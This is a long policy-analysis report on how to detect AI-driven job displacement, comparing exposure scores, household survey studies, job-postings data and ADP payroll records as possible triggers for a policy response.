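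The model has 300 people and 25 firms that each start with eight positions. Firms hire the cheapest adequate applicant and add positions they expect to be profitable. People take time to find openings, while each AI system applies to five firms every period. A firm replaces an employee with AI if the wage savings over 12 periods exceed the dismissal cost. With the wage set at 1 and the dismissal cost at 2, AI that costs 70% of the wage saves 0.3 × 12 = 3.6, so the firm dismisses the employee. At 90% of the wage, the saving is only 1.2 and the employee stays.

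| AI's cost as a share of the wage | Saving over 12 periods | Dismissals per run | Fall in human employment | Rise in unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3.6 | 22 | 12.2 | 4.1 points |
| 80% | 2.4 | 22 | 20.9 | 7.0 points |
| 90% | 1.2 | 0 | 22.4 | 7.5 points |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 27.7 | 9.2 points |

To separate layoffs from reduced hiring when AI costs 70% of the wage, Fofanah made dismissal so expensive that no firm used it. Human employment still fell by 5.0, so reduced hiring accounts for 5.0 of the 12.2 lost jobs and layoffs for the other 7.2. When AI costs 90% of the wage or more, all the losses come from reduced hiring. Total job losses are smallest when AI is cheap because firms expand, to 312 positions at 70% compared with 277 at 100%, and people get some of the new positions. If customer demand responds less to lower prices, reduced hiring accounts for more of the losses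 than layoffs even at 70% (13.0 jobs compared with 8.6).

Each run holds AI's price constant, but together the runs suggest that if AI at first cost nearly as much as an employee and then got cheaper, hiring would fall first, and layoffs would follow once the savings covered the cost of dismissal. A trigger based on layoffs would miss the earlier drop in hiring.

Fofanah writes that the model's parameters are stylized and "put no numbers on real markets". For instance, wages can't fall, and 300 people start out competing for 200 positions. The most important simplification for the unemployment rate is that nobody leaves the labor force. Each lost job therefore adds exactly one unemployed person (12.2 out of 300 is 4.1%), so the model overstates how clearly reduced hiring would show up in the official rate.

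### What studies of the household survey have found

Researchers have looked for displacement in the household survey by comparing occupations with high and low AI exposure. So far they have found little.

*Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), from the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, tracked the occupational mix, meaning the share of all workers in each occupation. If clerks went from 10% of workers to 8% and nurses gained the same 2 points, the mix would have shifted by 2 points. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* reports that the study covered the 33 months after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The study found that the mix was changing a little faster than in the past, but that the change had begun before AI was in wide use. Exposure to AI had no visible relationship with employment or unemployment. According to the 2026 Brookings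 review, the pace was similar to the years after 1984, when computers entered offices, and after 1996, when the commercial internet arrived, and slower than in the 1940s and 1950s.

The data in that study end in about August 2025, and AI has improved a great deal since. According to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*, a later update found the same stability, including in how long people from highly exposed occupations stay unemployed. But the occupational mix would not change if every occupation shrank by the same proportion, or if an occupation kept its size but stopped hiring beginners.

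In a 2025 study summarized in the Brookings review, Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, found that unemployment rose less among workers in occupations more exposed to AI than among other workers. The broad result held across several measures of exposure. AI may not yet have put many people out of work, or a general slowdown may have hit less exposed occupations harder and hidden a smaller AI effect.

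In March 2026 Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at the AI company Anthropic, compared unemployment among workers whose jobs are highly exposed to AI with unemployment among those whose jobs are barely exposed. According to an industry guide from Digital Applied (2026), the gap between the two groups had changed little since late 2022, and the change was not statistically significant.

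All three studies have the same weakness. Government interviewers classify unemployed people by their last job, so people who have never worked have no occupation and no exposure score. BLS counted 778,000 of these new entrants among the unemployed in October 2026. The unemployment figures also leave out people who gave up looking, and a former programmer who now works in a shop counts as a shop worker. The studies therefore mainly cover experienced workers who have lost or left a job and are still searching. Their results are better evidence against a wave of layoffs than against a fall in hiring, and they are compatible with the drop in young workers' employment in the payroll records. The SIEPR review similarly suggests that AI could be creating pockets of disruption that aggregate data hide. It puts unemployment among recent graduates at 5.6% in early 2026, when the national rate was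 about 4.3%.

### How reliable is the survey?

The household survey measures unemployment fairly well nationally but poorly for small groups. When unemployment is around 6%, the 90% margin of error on a monthly change in the national rate is about 0.3 percentage points. If a group lost a tenth of its jobs and this raised the national rate by 0.2 points, the increase would be within that margin.

The obvious remedy is to publish a separate unemployment rate for the exposed group, but the margin of error grows as the group gets smaller. An error of 300,000 in total unemployment is about 0.18 percentage points on the national rate. A group with 2% of the labor force has about one-fiftieth of the sample, so its margin of error is about seven times as large (the square root of 50), or 1.2 points. A jump from 4% to 14% would be obvious within a month, but a rise from 4% to 5% could easily be noise.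 Rates for larger groups already swing widely. The teenage rate fell from 14.6% to 12.1% between June and July 2026 and was back at 14.1% in August. The rate for adults without a high school diploma rose from 4.3% to 5.8% in October, while the rate for high school graduates fell. Averaging over a year would remove much of the noise but delay the signal by months.

Fewer households answer the survey than a decade ago. This shrinks the sample and could bias the results if people who have lost their jobs are more or less likely to respond than others. Statisticians can correct for known differences in age or region, but they don't know whether people in households that never reply have jobs.

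One advantage of the unemployment rate as a trigger is that BLS rarely revises it. BLS revises the household survey figures once a year, when it updates its seasonal adjustment, but it revises each monthly job count in both of the next two months. Its estimate of job growth for September 2026 went from 29,000 to 60,000 to 3,000, while the unemployment rate for that month has stayed at 4.2%.

October 2025 has no unemployment rate because BLS did not collect the data during the government shutdown. That month belongs to three of the three-month averages the Sahm rule uses, and two of them are still in the 12-month window for November 2026. The gap does not affect the current reading, because unemployment was then close to its peak and neither average could have been the lowest in the window. If a shutdown came when unemployment was at its low, the reading could depend on how the missing rate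 was estimated, so a law based on the rate would have to specify the method in advance.

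## How do researchers decide which jobs are exposed to AI?

The 19% gap in young workers' employment comes from comparing two groups of occupations, so it depends on which occupations count as exposed to AI. Most attempts to find AI displacement in job postings, wages or benefit claims rely on a similar comparison. A recession or a rise in interest rates lowers hiring in many occupations, so if hiring falls more in the exposed ones, that is a hint that AI is responsible.

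Researchers sort occupations in two main ways. Potential exposure measures how much of an occupation's work AI could speed up, and observed exposure measures how much of it people already use AI for.

### Potential exposure

Most studies take their scores from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, most of whom worked at OpenAI. They started from O*NET, a Department of Labor database that lists 19,265 tasks across 1,016 occupations. For each task, raters judged whether a language model could cut the time a person needs by at least half without lowering the quality. A task scores 1 if a model such as ChatGPT could do this alone, 0.5 if it would need extra software built around the model, and 0 otherwise. The occupation's score is the average:

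score = (tasks scoring 1 + 0.5 × tasks needing extra software) / all tasks

For interpreters and translators, human raters judged 76.5% of tasks directly exposed and arrived at an overall score of 82.4%. Those figures fit an occupation with 17 equally weighted tasks, of which 13 score 1, two score 0.5 and two score 0:

13 / 17 = 76.5%

(13 + 2 × 0.5) / 17 = 82.4%

A score of 82% for interpreters means that AI could make most of their listed tasks much faster. It is not the share of interpreters that AI could replace, or the share of an interpreter's job that it could do unaided. The paper deliberately leaves open whether faster work would help interpreters or displace them.

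The ratings also depend on judgment. The human raters knew language models well but mostly had no experience in the occupations. GPT-4, which rated every task separately, agreed with the humans about two-thirds of the time. The payroll study behind the 19% figure uses GPT-4's ratings.

### Observed exposure

Measures of observed exposure start from records of what people do with AI. Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, matched more than four million conversations with Anthropic's Claude to O*NET tasks. They classified 57% of use as assisting a person, such as helping them learn something or working with them to improve a draft, and 43% as replacing the person's effort, such as completing a request they handed over.

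Anthropic's Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) combined recorded AI use with the 2023 ratings to score occupations. A task counts only if it has at least 100 recorded work uses and was rated 0.5 or 1 in 2023. It scores 1 if all of its use replaces the person's effort, 0.5 if all of it assists the person, and somewhere in between if the use is mixed. An occupation's score is the average of its task scores, weighted by how much working time each task takes.

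With invented numbers for the insurance company's customer service staff, the calculation looks like this:

| Task | Share of time | 2023 rating | Claude use | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering routine written questions | 40% | 1 | Replaces | 1 |
| Drafting letters about claims | 20% | 1 | Assists | 0.5 |
| Updating customer records | 20% | 0.5 | Fewer than 100 uses | 0 |
| Calming upset callers | 20% | 0 | Assists | 0 |

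Weighted by time, potential exposure is 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.7 and observed exposure is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. The last task scores 0 even though staff use Claude for it, because the 2023 raters thought AI could not help with it.

The gap between the two measures is usually much wider than in this example. For computing and mathematical occupations, potential exposure is 94% and observed exposure is 33%. Computer programmers have the highest observed score, at 75%, and data entry keyers reach 67%. About 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, have an observed score of zero. Some of the gap is work that AI could do but people have not handed over. The 2023 raters rated authorizing drug refills as fully exposed, for instance, but Massenkoff and McCrory had not seen Claude do it.

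Observed exposure separates replacement from assistance, which in principle makes it a better guide to displacement, but the separation is rough. If a paralegal asks Claude for a complete summary and pastes it into a file, that counts as replacement, even though she keeps her job. When ten claims handlers draft faster with Claude's help, their use counts as assistance, but their employer may need only eight of them next year. The measure gives assistance half weight by convention, and nobody has estimated that weight from actual job losses.

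### How the choice changes who counts

California's tracker of unemployment insurance claims uses both potential and observed exposure. *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) defines high exposure as the top quarter of scores on each measure. The top quarter starts at 0.49 for potential exposure but at 0.107 for observed exposure, so an occupation can count as highly exposed on the observed measure when Claude use covers only about a tenth of its work. An occupation that scored 0.2 on both measures would be in the high group for observed exposure and the middle group for potential exposure.

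The top quarter of exposure scores is always the same share of the total, however far AI has spread. If every occupation's exposure doubled, the same occupations would still be at the top. This measure is acceptable for comparing groups, but governments can't use it to detect that AI now affects more people. Massenkoff and McCrory also use the top quarter, and they note that a fixed cutoff might work better if AI advances quickly.

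The half weight for tasks that need extra software creates a problem for a fixed cutoff. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) counted the American workers in occupations that score above 0.5 under different values of that weight. They used GPT-4's 2023 ratings and their own new ratings, which seven open AI models produced with the help of recent news and research.

| Weight for tasks that need extra software | Workers above 0.5, 2023 ratings | Workers above 0.5, new ratings |
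|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 million | 13.9 million |
| 0.5 (the usual choice) | 36.2 million | 39.0 million |
| 1 | 74.1 million | 48.7 million |

The same 2023 ratings of what AI can do can produce a count of 5.5 million or 74.1 million exposed workers, depending on how much weight is given to software that nobody has built yet. Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle the right weight, because that software doesn't exist.

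The ratings of individual occupations also change a lot. In a version of the new ratings that the researchers adjusted toward Claude usage, court reporters fall from 0.96 to 0.21 and paralegals rise from 0.53 to 0.86. The share of the lowest-paid fifth of workers above the cutoff falls from 4.7% to 0.5%, and the share of the highest-paid fifth rises from 34.2% to 38.4%. A retraining program that used this version would send more of its money to well-paid workers than one that used the 2023 ratings.

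### Ratings from 2023

The 2023 raters judged the systems of early 2023, and AI has changed a lot since then. In October 2025 the best AI agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, a test that uses real freelance jobs. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) traces how policy studies have kept using the 2023 ratings, often without mentioning the limitations that the original paper listed.

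Observed exposure only partly solves the problem, because it never counts tasks that the 2023 raters scored 0, however much people use AI for them. So far this excludes only about 3% of Claude use, but the share will probably grow as AI takes on work that looked impossible in 2023.

Rating the tasks again is difficult because newer AI models can disagree about exposure. Lund and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Yin and others that gave the original rating instructions to ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. The highest average exposure among the models was 3.6 times the lowest. The models disagreed most about supervisors and jobs that mix physical and mental work.

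Clearer instructions may resolve much of the disagreement between models. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), three models that followed the same newer set of instructions gave average occupation scores of 29.0, 29.3 and 33.1 out of 100. Models that agree can still be wrong, since they may make the same mistakes about what a job involves, but a legislature could at least expect similar results if the scoring were repeated.

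### Capability and actual use

Whether workers use AI is a separate question, and the best evidence comes from surveys of workers. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) survey about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 online every quarter. They show each worker the ten most important tasks in their occupation and ask which ones they do and which of those they use generative AI for. In May 2026, 45% of workers used generative AI for their jobs.

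Exposure scores predict workers' use of generative AI only moderately well, explaining between 5% and 53% of the differences across occupations, depending on the score. They overestimate use most in clerical work. Potential exposure predicts that 61% of customer service representatives would use generative AI, but 30% do. For receptionists, it predicts 54%, but about 8% use it. Bick and colleagues suggest that privacy rules, rigid procedures and limited technical skills limit use among these workers.

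Low AI use among employees is compatible with displacement as well as slow adoption. Customer service representatives rank second among all occupations in observed exposure, partly because companies connect Claude directly to their own software. A company that uses software to answer customers does not need its staff to use AI, and the staff it lets go drop out of surveys of people at work. These surveys are therefore better at detecting assistance than replacement.

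Usage records have a different limitation, because the company that holds them usually doesn't know the user's occupation. More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations in one dataset fall under editing written material, a listed task in occupations that employ only 2.4% of workers. Most of those users are probably outside these occupations, such as lawyers, managers or students. Bick and colleagues compared records from Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot with their own survey, and no two of the four sources had a correlation above 0.4 across tasks. Claude's customers also lean toward programming, so a measure based only on Claude's records will understate exposure in occupations whose workers favor other products.

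The share of work hours spent using AI is more informative than the share of workers who use it, since someone who asks a chatbot one question a week counts as a user. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026) reports that employed adults spent 4.1% to 6.3% of their work hours using generative AI between late 2024 and mid-2026. They reported saving less time than that. Reported savings rose from 1.6% of work hours in the first quarter of 2025 to 2.2% a year later, according to FRED's public data series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*.

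Based on those numbers, employment would be only about 2% lower than otherwise if employers had turned every saved hour into a lost job. Meng and Chen find that comparisons of more and less exposed occupations in the household survey are too imprecise to rule out a drop of that size. The 2% figure excludes work that companies automate without their employees' involvement, so the largest possible drop is higher.

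In its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, the Census Bureau asks firms whether they use AI. This can pick up automation that employees never see. But a firm that uses one chatbot counts the same as a firm that has automated a department, and the answers don't identify the occupations affected.

Hours of AI use by occupation would be the most useful data for triggering a policy response. A public series exists, but it is very noisy. FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted* shows the share of scientists' work hours assisted by AI rising from 3.2% in the third quarter of 2025 to 12.7% in the first quarter of 2026, then falling to 10.1%. The survey probably reaches only a few dozen scientists each quarter.

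### What a trigger would need

A trigger aimed at AI displacement would need a list of exposed occupations, which a trigger for ordinary unemployment benefits does not. The law would have to specify whether to use potential or observed exposure, how much weight to give tasks where AI needs extra software to help, and whether the cutoff is fixed or relative. Researchers now make these choices study by study. If the law left these decisions to the agency running the program, the agency could legally raise or lower the number of covered workers by tens of millions.

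The source would also have to be public and likely to last. Anthropic publishes its usage data voluntarily and could stop publishing it or change its method. The company also has a commercial interest in how people see AI's effect on jobs. The worker survey is independent, but it depends on grants, and FRED lists no date for the next release of the time-savings series. Mouchel and colleagues' approach is closer to what a government could run itself, because it uses open models and a public task database and keeps every dated version.

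Revising the list of exposed occupations is the hardest part, because it can change the exposure gap even when the employment figures stay the same. Suppose there are three occupations with 100 workers each. Over a year, the first loses 10 jobs, the second stays level and the third gains two. If the first two count as exposed, employment falls 5% in the exposed group and rises 2% in the other, a gap of 7 points. If a revision moves the second occupation to the less exposed group, employment falls 10% in the exposed group and rises 1% in the other. The gap becomes 11 points, which would set off a trigger set at 10.

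The law could prevent this by requiring the agency to calculate each year's change with a single list, and to publish the old and new lists side by side before switching. It could also set revision dates in advance, so that nobody could time a revision to start or stop payments. O*NET has changed in twelve quarterly updates since 2023, so even a law that kept the 2023 ratings forever would need a rule for tasks that have disappeared. Annual revisions are probably frequent enough. More frequent revisions would follow AI more closely but leave less time to see whether employment in the listed occupations was really falling.

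## Do job postings fall before jobs do?

Employers usually stop advertising jobs before they start cutting them, so job postings should signal AI displacement earlier than unemployment does. But vacancies gave little advance notice in past recessions. Postings in the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in spring 2022, about six months before ChatGPT's release that November. A trigger based on those postings could have gone off before the technology was in wide use.

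### What each source counts

Official figures on job openings, including the vacancy rate, come from the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS). JOLTS counts positions open on the last business day of the month, including those an employer is filling by word of mouth, so a job that opens on the 5th and fills on the 20th never appears in the count. The figures come out four to six weeks after the month ends.

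The Bureau of Labor Statistics revises each JOLTS figure a month later, and once a year it revises the previous five years. It cut its estimate of October 2025 openings from 7.67 million to 7.45 million, a larger revision than usual because the agency had suspended a step that keeps JOLTS consistent with its bigger payroll survey. The government shutdown also made the September 2025 figures less reliable. According to ZipRecruiter's *October Job Openings Rise, Hinting at a Labor Market Rebound*, they combine partial reports that businesses filed during the shutdown with data collected in November.

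The main drawback of JOLTS for detecting AI displacement is that it classifies openings by industry, not occupation. An insurer's openings for claims handlers and building managers both count under finance and insurance. The industry figures are also volatile. In the information industry, which includes software publishers, the openings rate fell from 6.5% in September 2025 to 4.1% in October and 3.1% in November.

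Online advertisements are faster and more detailed. The job site Indeed collects ads from across the internet and from its own customers, and removes duplicates. Its research arm, Hiring Lab, publishes a seasonally adjusted daily index every week in the *Job Postings Tracker*. Each day's value is an average of the latest seven days, with February 1, 2020 set to 100. The index covers seven countries, with separate series for occupational groups such as software development in all of them except Ireland. A new seasonal adjustment method in November 2024 changed its historical numbers.

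Lightcast, a company that sells labor market data, collects job ads from more than 220,000 websites. According to its *Job Posting Analytics (JPA) Methodology*, most ads from frequently visited sites reach the database within 36 hours, and some arrive up to 14 days late. Most academic studies of postings use Lightcast data because its software assigns each ad an occupation, an employer and a list of skills.

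| Source | What it counts | Delay | Occupations? | Revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JOLTS | Positions open on the last business day of the month | 4 to 6 weeks | No, industries only | After one month, then five years of data annually |
| Indeed | Ads on its site, from many sources | About a week | Broad groups | When the method changes |
| Lightcast | Ads from over 220,000 sites | 36 hours to 14 days | Detailed | Whole history, every month |

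Lightcast reprocesses its whole archive of job ads each month with its latest software. This lets researchers search old ads for newly added skills, such as building AI agents. But it is a problem for a policy trigger, because the number that started a payment might have changed a month later. The law would have to require the agency to save a copy of each release.

Comparing job postings over long periods is also risky because the kinds of jobs that employers advertise online have probably changed (Liu and Webber, *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior*, 2026). Online ads still cover farming, construction and personal services poorly. Even so, Indeed Hiring Lab's *Comparing Indeed Data with Public Employment Statistics* (2024) found that Indeed's postings largely match official job openings, both in aggregate and across sectors.

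### How much earlier should postings move?

Suppose an occupation has 100,000 workers and 3% of them leave each month, which is close to the national rate. Employers hire 3,000 people a month to replace them. Then AI takes over some of the work, and employers immediately cut job postings by 20% and hiring by the same share, to 2,400 people a month. Employment is only 0.6% lower after one month, about 3% lower after six months and about 6% lower after a year.

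In this example, postings would give a warning months before anyone could see the change in employment. The lead depends on employers cutting hiring while keeping their current staff. In a recession, they tend to cut hiring and lay off staff within a short time, so most of the lead disappears.

Michaillat and Saez judged that falling vacancies and rising unemployment, the two indicators in their minimum rule, signal a recession about equally fast. Vacancies alone would have signaled slightly earlier than unemployment in 1990 and 2001, but in 2008 they would have signaled later. The comparison covers few recessions. JOLTS data go back only to the 2001 recession, and the vacancy figures for earlier recessions come from an index of help-wanted ads in big-city newspapers.

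Vacancies alone would also have given a serious false alarm in 2022–2023. The openings rate peaked at 7.5% in March 2022 and fell to 4% by December 2025 (Irwin 2026, *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*). The vacancy gap was already rising in 2022 and peaked in 2023, yet unemployment in July 2023 was only 3.5%. Michaillat and Saez think the pandemic may be the reason, because it left far more vacancies than usual at any given unemployment rate. Many of the openings that disappeared were probably ones employers had struggled to fill, so losing them put no one out of work.

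The same thing could happen in a single occupation. If companies advertised twice as many programming jobs as usual in 2021 and then went back to normal, a rule that measures the drop from the recent peak would show a 50% decline.

### Exposed occupations declined before ChatGPT

The New York Fed's *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026) tests the timing with Lightcast job ads from 2018 to 2025. It counts an occupation as highly exposed if it scores at least 0.2 on Anthropic's measure of observed exposure. For each quarter, it estimates the gap in postings between highly exposed occupations and the rest, after removing each occupation's usual level and economy-wide swings. It measures this gap relative to the third quarter of 2022, the last before ChatGPT's release.

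Exposed occupations were already losing ground before ChatGPT's release, the decline didn't clearly speed up afterward, and the gap stopped widening after 2023. If AI had caused the decline, the gap should have stayed near zero before the release and grown afterward. The results are similar with other cutoffs for high exposure.

Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) found in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* that the risk of being on unemployment benefits also began rising in exposed occupations in early 2022. Economists still dispute whether higher interest rates explain the turn, but ChatGPT did not start it, because it was not released until November 2022.

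Dodini and Smith of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas reached a different conclusion in *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*, using Lightcast job ads in Texas. They compared more and less exposed occupations within the same industry, so that a slump in technology companies, for example, would not be mistaken for an effect of AI. Postings were 5% lower by the end of 2023, and about 8% lower by early 2025, in occupations where AI could automate 10 percentage points more of the tasks. National data gave similar results.

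Dodini and Smith also tracked companies that were in the data throughout. The more exposed ones had cut their postings by 8% to 9% by early 2026, so new companies that need fewer people do not explain the drop. But comparing occupations within an industry does not remove a decline already under way in that industry when ChatGPT came out. The New York Fed's analysis of a longer period makes it hard to attribute the drop in 2022 and 2023 to AI, though AI could have added to it later.

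Dodini and Smith estimate that AI reduced all online postings in Texas by 1.8% in 2024 and 2.6% in 2025. Even if they are right, the effect would be hard to see in the official count of job openings. ABC News' *US job openings rose to 7.7 million in October* (2026) reports 7.7 million openings. A 2.6% reduction in that number would be about 200,000, which is less than BLS's revision to its October 2025 figure.

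Liu and Webber of the Federal Reserve Board compared employers instead of occupations. For September 2023 to November 2025, they checked whether companies and industries that adopted more AI went on to post fewer jobs. They counted a company as an adopter if its earlier ads had asked for AI skills, and measured adoption by industry with a Census Bureau survey. Across about a million companies, AI adoption was associated with a negligible increase in postings of 0.04% to 0.13%. The result does not rule out losses in particular occupations, because a company that replaces ads for copywriters with ads for salespeople has the same total. Companies that recruit AI specialists may also be growing for other reasons.

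### The rebound since 2025

Indeed Hiring Lab found that postings for occupations more exposed to AI fell more than others between May 2022 and May 2026, but also recovered more between May 2025 and May 2026. Software development postings rose almost 15% from late February 2025 to mid-2026, while all postings fell 7%. Software development postings were still 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level.

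The official survey has since shown a similar pattern. Employers added a net 214,000 openings in October 2026. Openings rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services, but fell on net elsewhere. Irwin notes that these two fields seem to be among the most vulnerable to AI, though one month of industry data is weak evidence.

A trigger that compared postings in exposed and less exposed occupations would therefore probably have switched on in 2022 or 2023, when AI could do little of the work in exposed occupations unaided. It would have been moving toward switching off in 2026, even though AI could do far more by then. The rebound might mean that AI creates demand for people who can direct it, or that companies had cut too deeply after the pandemic, but postings data alone aren't enough to tell which.

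Britain had a similar decline. *Nine Raters, One Index* ranks occupations by exposure to AI and compares their online job ads, using Office for National Statistics counts by occupation, district and quarter. Ads for more exposed occupations have fallen relative to others since ChatGPT's release. But the more exposed occupations are largely those that people can do from home (the correlation is 0.82), so the study does not attribute the fall to AI. The statistics office stopped publishing the number of live ads after July 2025 and now counts only new ones, so a trigger that relied only on the old figure would have lost its data.

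By late June 2026, 9.4% of British job ads on Indeed mentioned AI, up from about 2% in 2023, while hiring was falling in many kinds of office work, according to The Decoder's *UK's job market is splitting in two as AI demand surges*. The recovery in software jobs varies by country. Software's share of all postings has risen since early 2025 in most of the large economies Indeed tracks, but not in Germany or France.

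### Junior and senior jobs

If AI does the routine drafting and coding that companies used to give beginners, ads for junior positions should fall before ads for senior ones. So far they have not. The New York Fed economists compared junior and senior ads within the same highly exposed occupations and found that the difference fluctuated without a trend. The Economic Innovation Group's *Looking for the Ladder* reports that junior and senior postings fell roughly in parallel from spring 2022, and that junior postings stabilized sooner.

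This is consistent with the payroll data, in which employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations has fallen. People leave that age group when they turn 26, and only new hires replace them. A general hiring slowdown therefore shrinks the youngest group fastest, even if employers cut junior and senior recruitment equally. Older applicants also fill some of the jobs advertised as junior. A trigger based on the ratio of junior to senior postings would not have gone off while young people's employment fell.

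The recent recovery in software postings has favored experienced workers. Senior positions made up 71% of the increase between May 2025 and May 2026, and jobs with AI in the title made up 37% (some ads are in both groups). If this continues, total software postings could rise while beginners find no more openings than before.

### The tasks inside the advertisement

Companies can also keep a job title and change the work. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, looked for such changes in 9.4 million American job ads, sampled from more than 188 million that Lightcast collected between January 2021 and June 2025. They used a language model to list the tasks in each ad and assess whether current AI tools could substantially reduce the time each task takes. Each ad gets its own exposure score, so two ads for the same occupation can score differently.

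Average exposure rose until early 2022, fell through 2023 and then partly recovered. It can fall because companies advertise fewer exposed jobs or because they remove exposed tasks from the jobs they still advertise. Suppose half of all ads are for analysts, with an exposure of 0.6, and half are for nurses, with 0.2. The average is 0.40. Later only 40% are for analysts, and the analysts' score has dropped to 0.5. The average is now 0.32, a fall of 0.08:

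Fewer analyst ads, at the old scores: (0.4 − 0.5) × 0.6 + (0.6 − 0.5) × 0.2 = −0.04

Different analyst tasks, at the old shares: 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.6) = −0.05

Both changes together: (0.4 − 0.5) × (0.5 − 0.6) = +0.01

From the third quarter of 2023 onward, changes in which jobs companies advertised explain 52% of the fall in the ads' exposure to AI. Changes in the tasks listed for those jobs explain 39.5%, and the interaction between the two explains the rest. The mix of jobs explains about 71% of the fall among senior ads, while both changes contributed among junior ads.

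A count of ads by occupation misses rewritten tasks. That omission is reasonable if the count triggers payments to people who lose work, since workers whose tasks are rewritten still have jobs. It matters more for training policy, because a beginner may find the same number of openings but lack the skills required. The timing is also a problem, because exposure began to fall in 2022, before companies had the tools to reorganize much work around AI.

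### Ads without jobs, and jobs without ads

Lightcast itself cautions that postings measure recruitment marketing, which is only loosely related to vacancies. An employer may leave an ad up to collect résumés for later, or to look as though it is growing. JOLTS partly avoids this problem because, unlike data scraped from online ads, it counts only positions with work available that could start within 30 days.

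AI makes the problem worse by making ads easier to write, an effect that Wiles and Horton found in a 2025 study cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. Suppose real openings in an occupation fall by 15%, but employers post 20% more ads for each opening. The number of ads then rises by 2% (0.85 × 1.20 = 1.02), so the data don't show the decline. Office employers are probably among the heaviest users of AI writing tools, so the distortion may be largest in exposed occupations, where it would hide displacement.

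Duplicates are a more manageable problem. The same ad often appears on many sites, so Lightcast removes up to 80% of the ads it collects. It treats matching ads within 60 days as one posting, so a job advertised all year counts as six postings. If companies began reposting ads more often, the count would rise without any new jobs.

Other jobs are never advertised. *Job postings aren't jobs* cites research by Steven Davis and colleagues, who found in JOLTS data that workplaces reporting no vacancies at the end of a month made more than 40% of the next month's hires. Some of those jobs opened and filled between two counts, and others went to people who approached the employer or whom the employer already knew. A fall in unadvertised hiring would appear in the hires figures but not in postings. If AI greatly increases the number of applications and employers hire through personal contacts instead,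 postings would fall without any loss of jobs.

### How postings score on the five tests

Despite these problems, junior vacancies ranked in the top group when two think tanks, the European Policy Centre and the Open Markets Institute, brought economists, officials and civil society groups to Brussels in June 2026 to rank possible indicators of AI's effect on work. According to *The EU Needs Dedicated Capacity to Track AI's Impact on Jobs* (Goodger and Wierzbicka, 2026), the other indicators in that group were AI exposure and adoption by occupation, changes in company structure due to AI, and the share of GDP that goes to workers.

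The organizers wanted measures for a European monitoring system because overall employment figures show little displacement so far, while warnings of disruption keep growing. Junior vacancies are a suitable measure because a company can stop hiring beginners without dismissing anyone. Participants also warned that the four indicators differ widely in reliability and in how well they show whether AI caused a change, and the American evidence on junior job ads supports that warning.

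| Test | Official openings (JOLTS) | Online ads (Indeed, Lightcast) |
|---|---|---|
| Moves early | Fair: about level with unemployment in recessions, probably earlier if employers only cut hiring | Fair, for the same reason |
| Prompt and stable figures | Fair: a month or more late, with large revisions | Mixed: days or weeks late, but companies can rewrite the history |
| Separates AI from other causes | Poor: no occupations | Poor: exposed ads fell before ChatGPT and recovered as AI improved |
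| Catches reduced hiring | Good | Good, for jobs that employers advertise |
| Hard to distort | Fair: employers report specific positions | Poor: AI makes ads cheap, and reposting inflates the count |

A law could trigger a response only when JOLTS openings and online ads both fall, since the two have different weaknesses. JOLTS would guard against ads with no job behind them, and the ads would show which occupations were shrinking. This trigger would still have raised a false alarm in 2022–2023, when both fell. To avoid that, the law would also have to require a fall in hiring or employment.

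## What do payroll and hiring records show?

Payroll records are better evidence of a fall in employment than job ads, because employers can advertise jobs without filling them. The most detailed records come from ADP, which runs payroll for firms with more than 26 million American workers, about one in six. The 19% gap in young workers' employment comes from these records. Most economists accept that the records show employment has weakened for young people in exposed occupations, but they disagree about the cause and about how closely ADP's clients resemble the rest of the economy.

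### Where the 19% comes from

Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed a fixed set of firms that ADP served in every month from January 2021 to June 2026, so new ADP clients aren't counted as hiring. These firms had between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month. The researchers kept full-time workers under 70 and matched their job titles to occupations. About 30% of the titles were missing, so where possible they used the same worker's occupation from another month. They then split occupations into five groups by GPT-4's exposure ratings and tracked employment in each group by age.

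Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment in the two most exposed groups fell about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026. In the other three groups it grew about 10%. If the exposed occupations had started with 1,000 young workers and kept pace with the rest, they would have had 1,100 by June 2026. They had 890:

890 / 1,100 = 0.81, a shortfall of 19%

Much of that shortfall comes from the 10% growth in the comparison group. If employment in the less exposed occupations had not grown, the same loss of exposed jobs would have produced a gap of only 11%. A recession that hit restaurants and building sites and wiped out that growth would therefore narrow the gap from 19% to 11%, and a trigger based on the gap alone might switch off even though young customer service workers were no better off. A law would do better to set a separate condition for employment in the exposed group.

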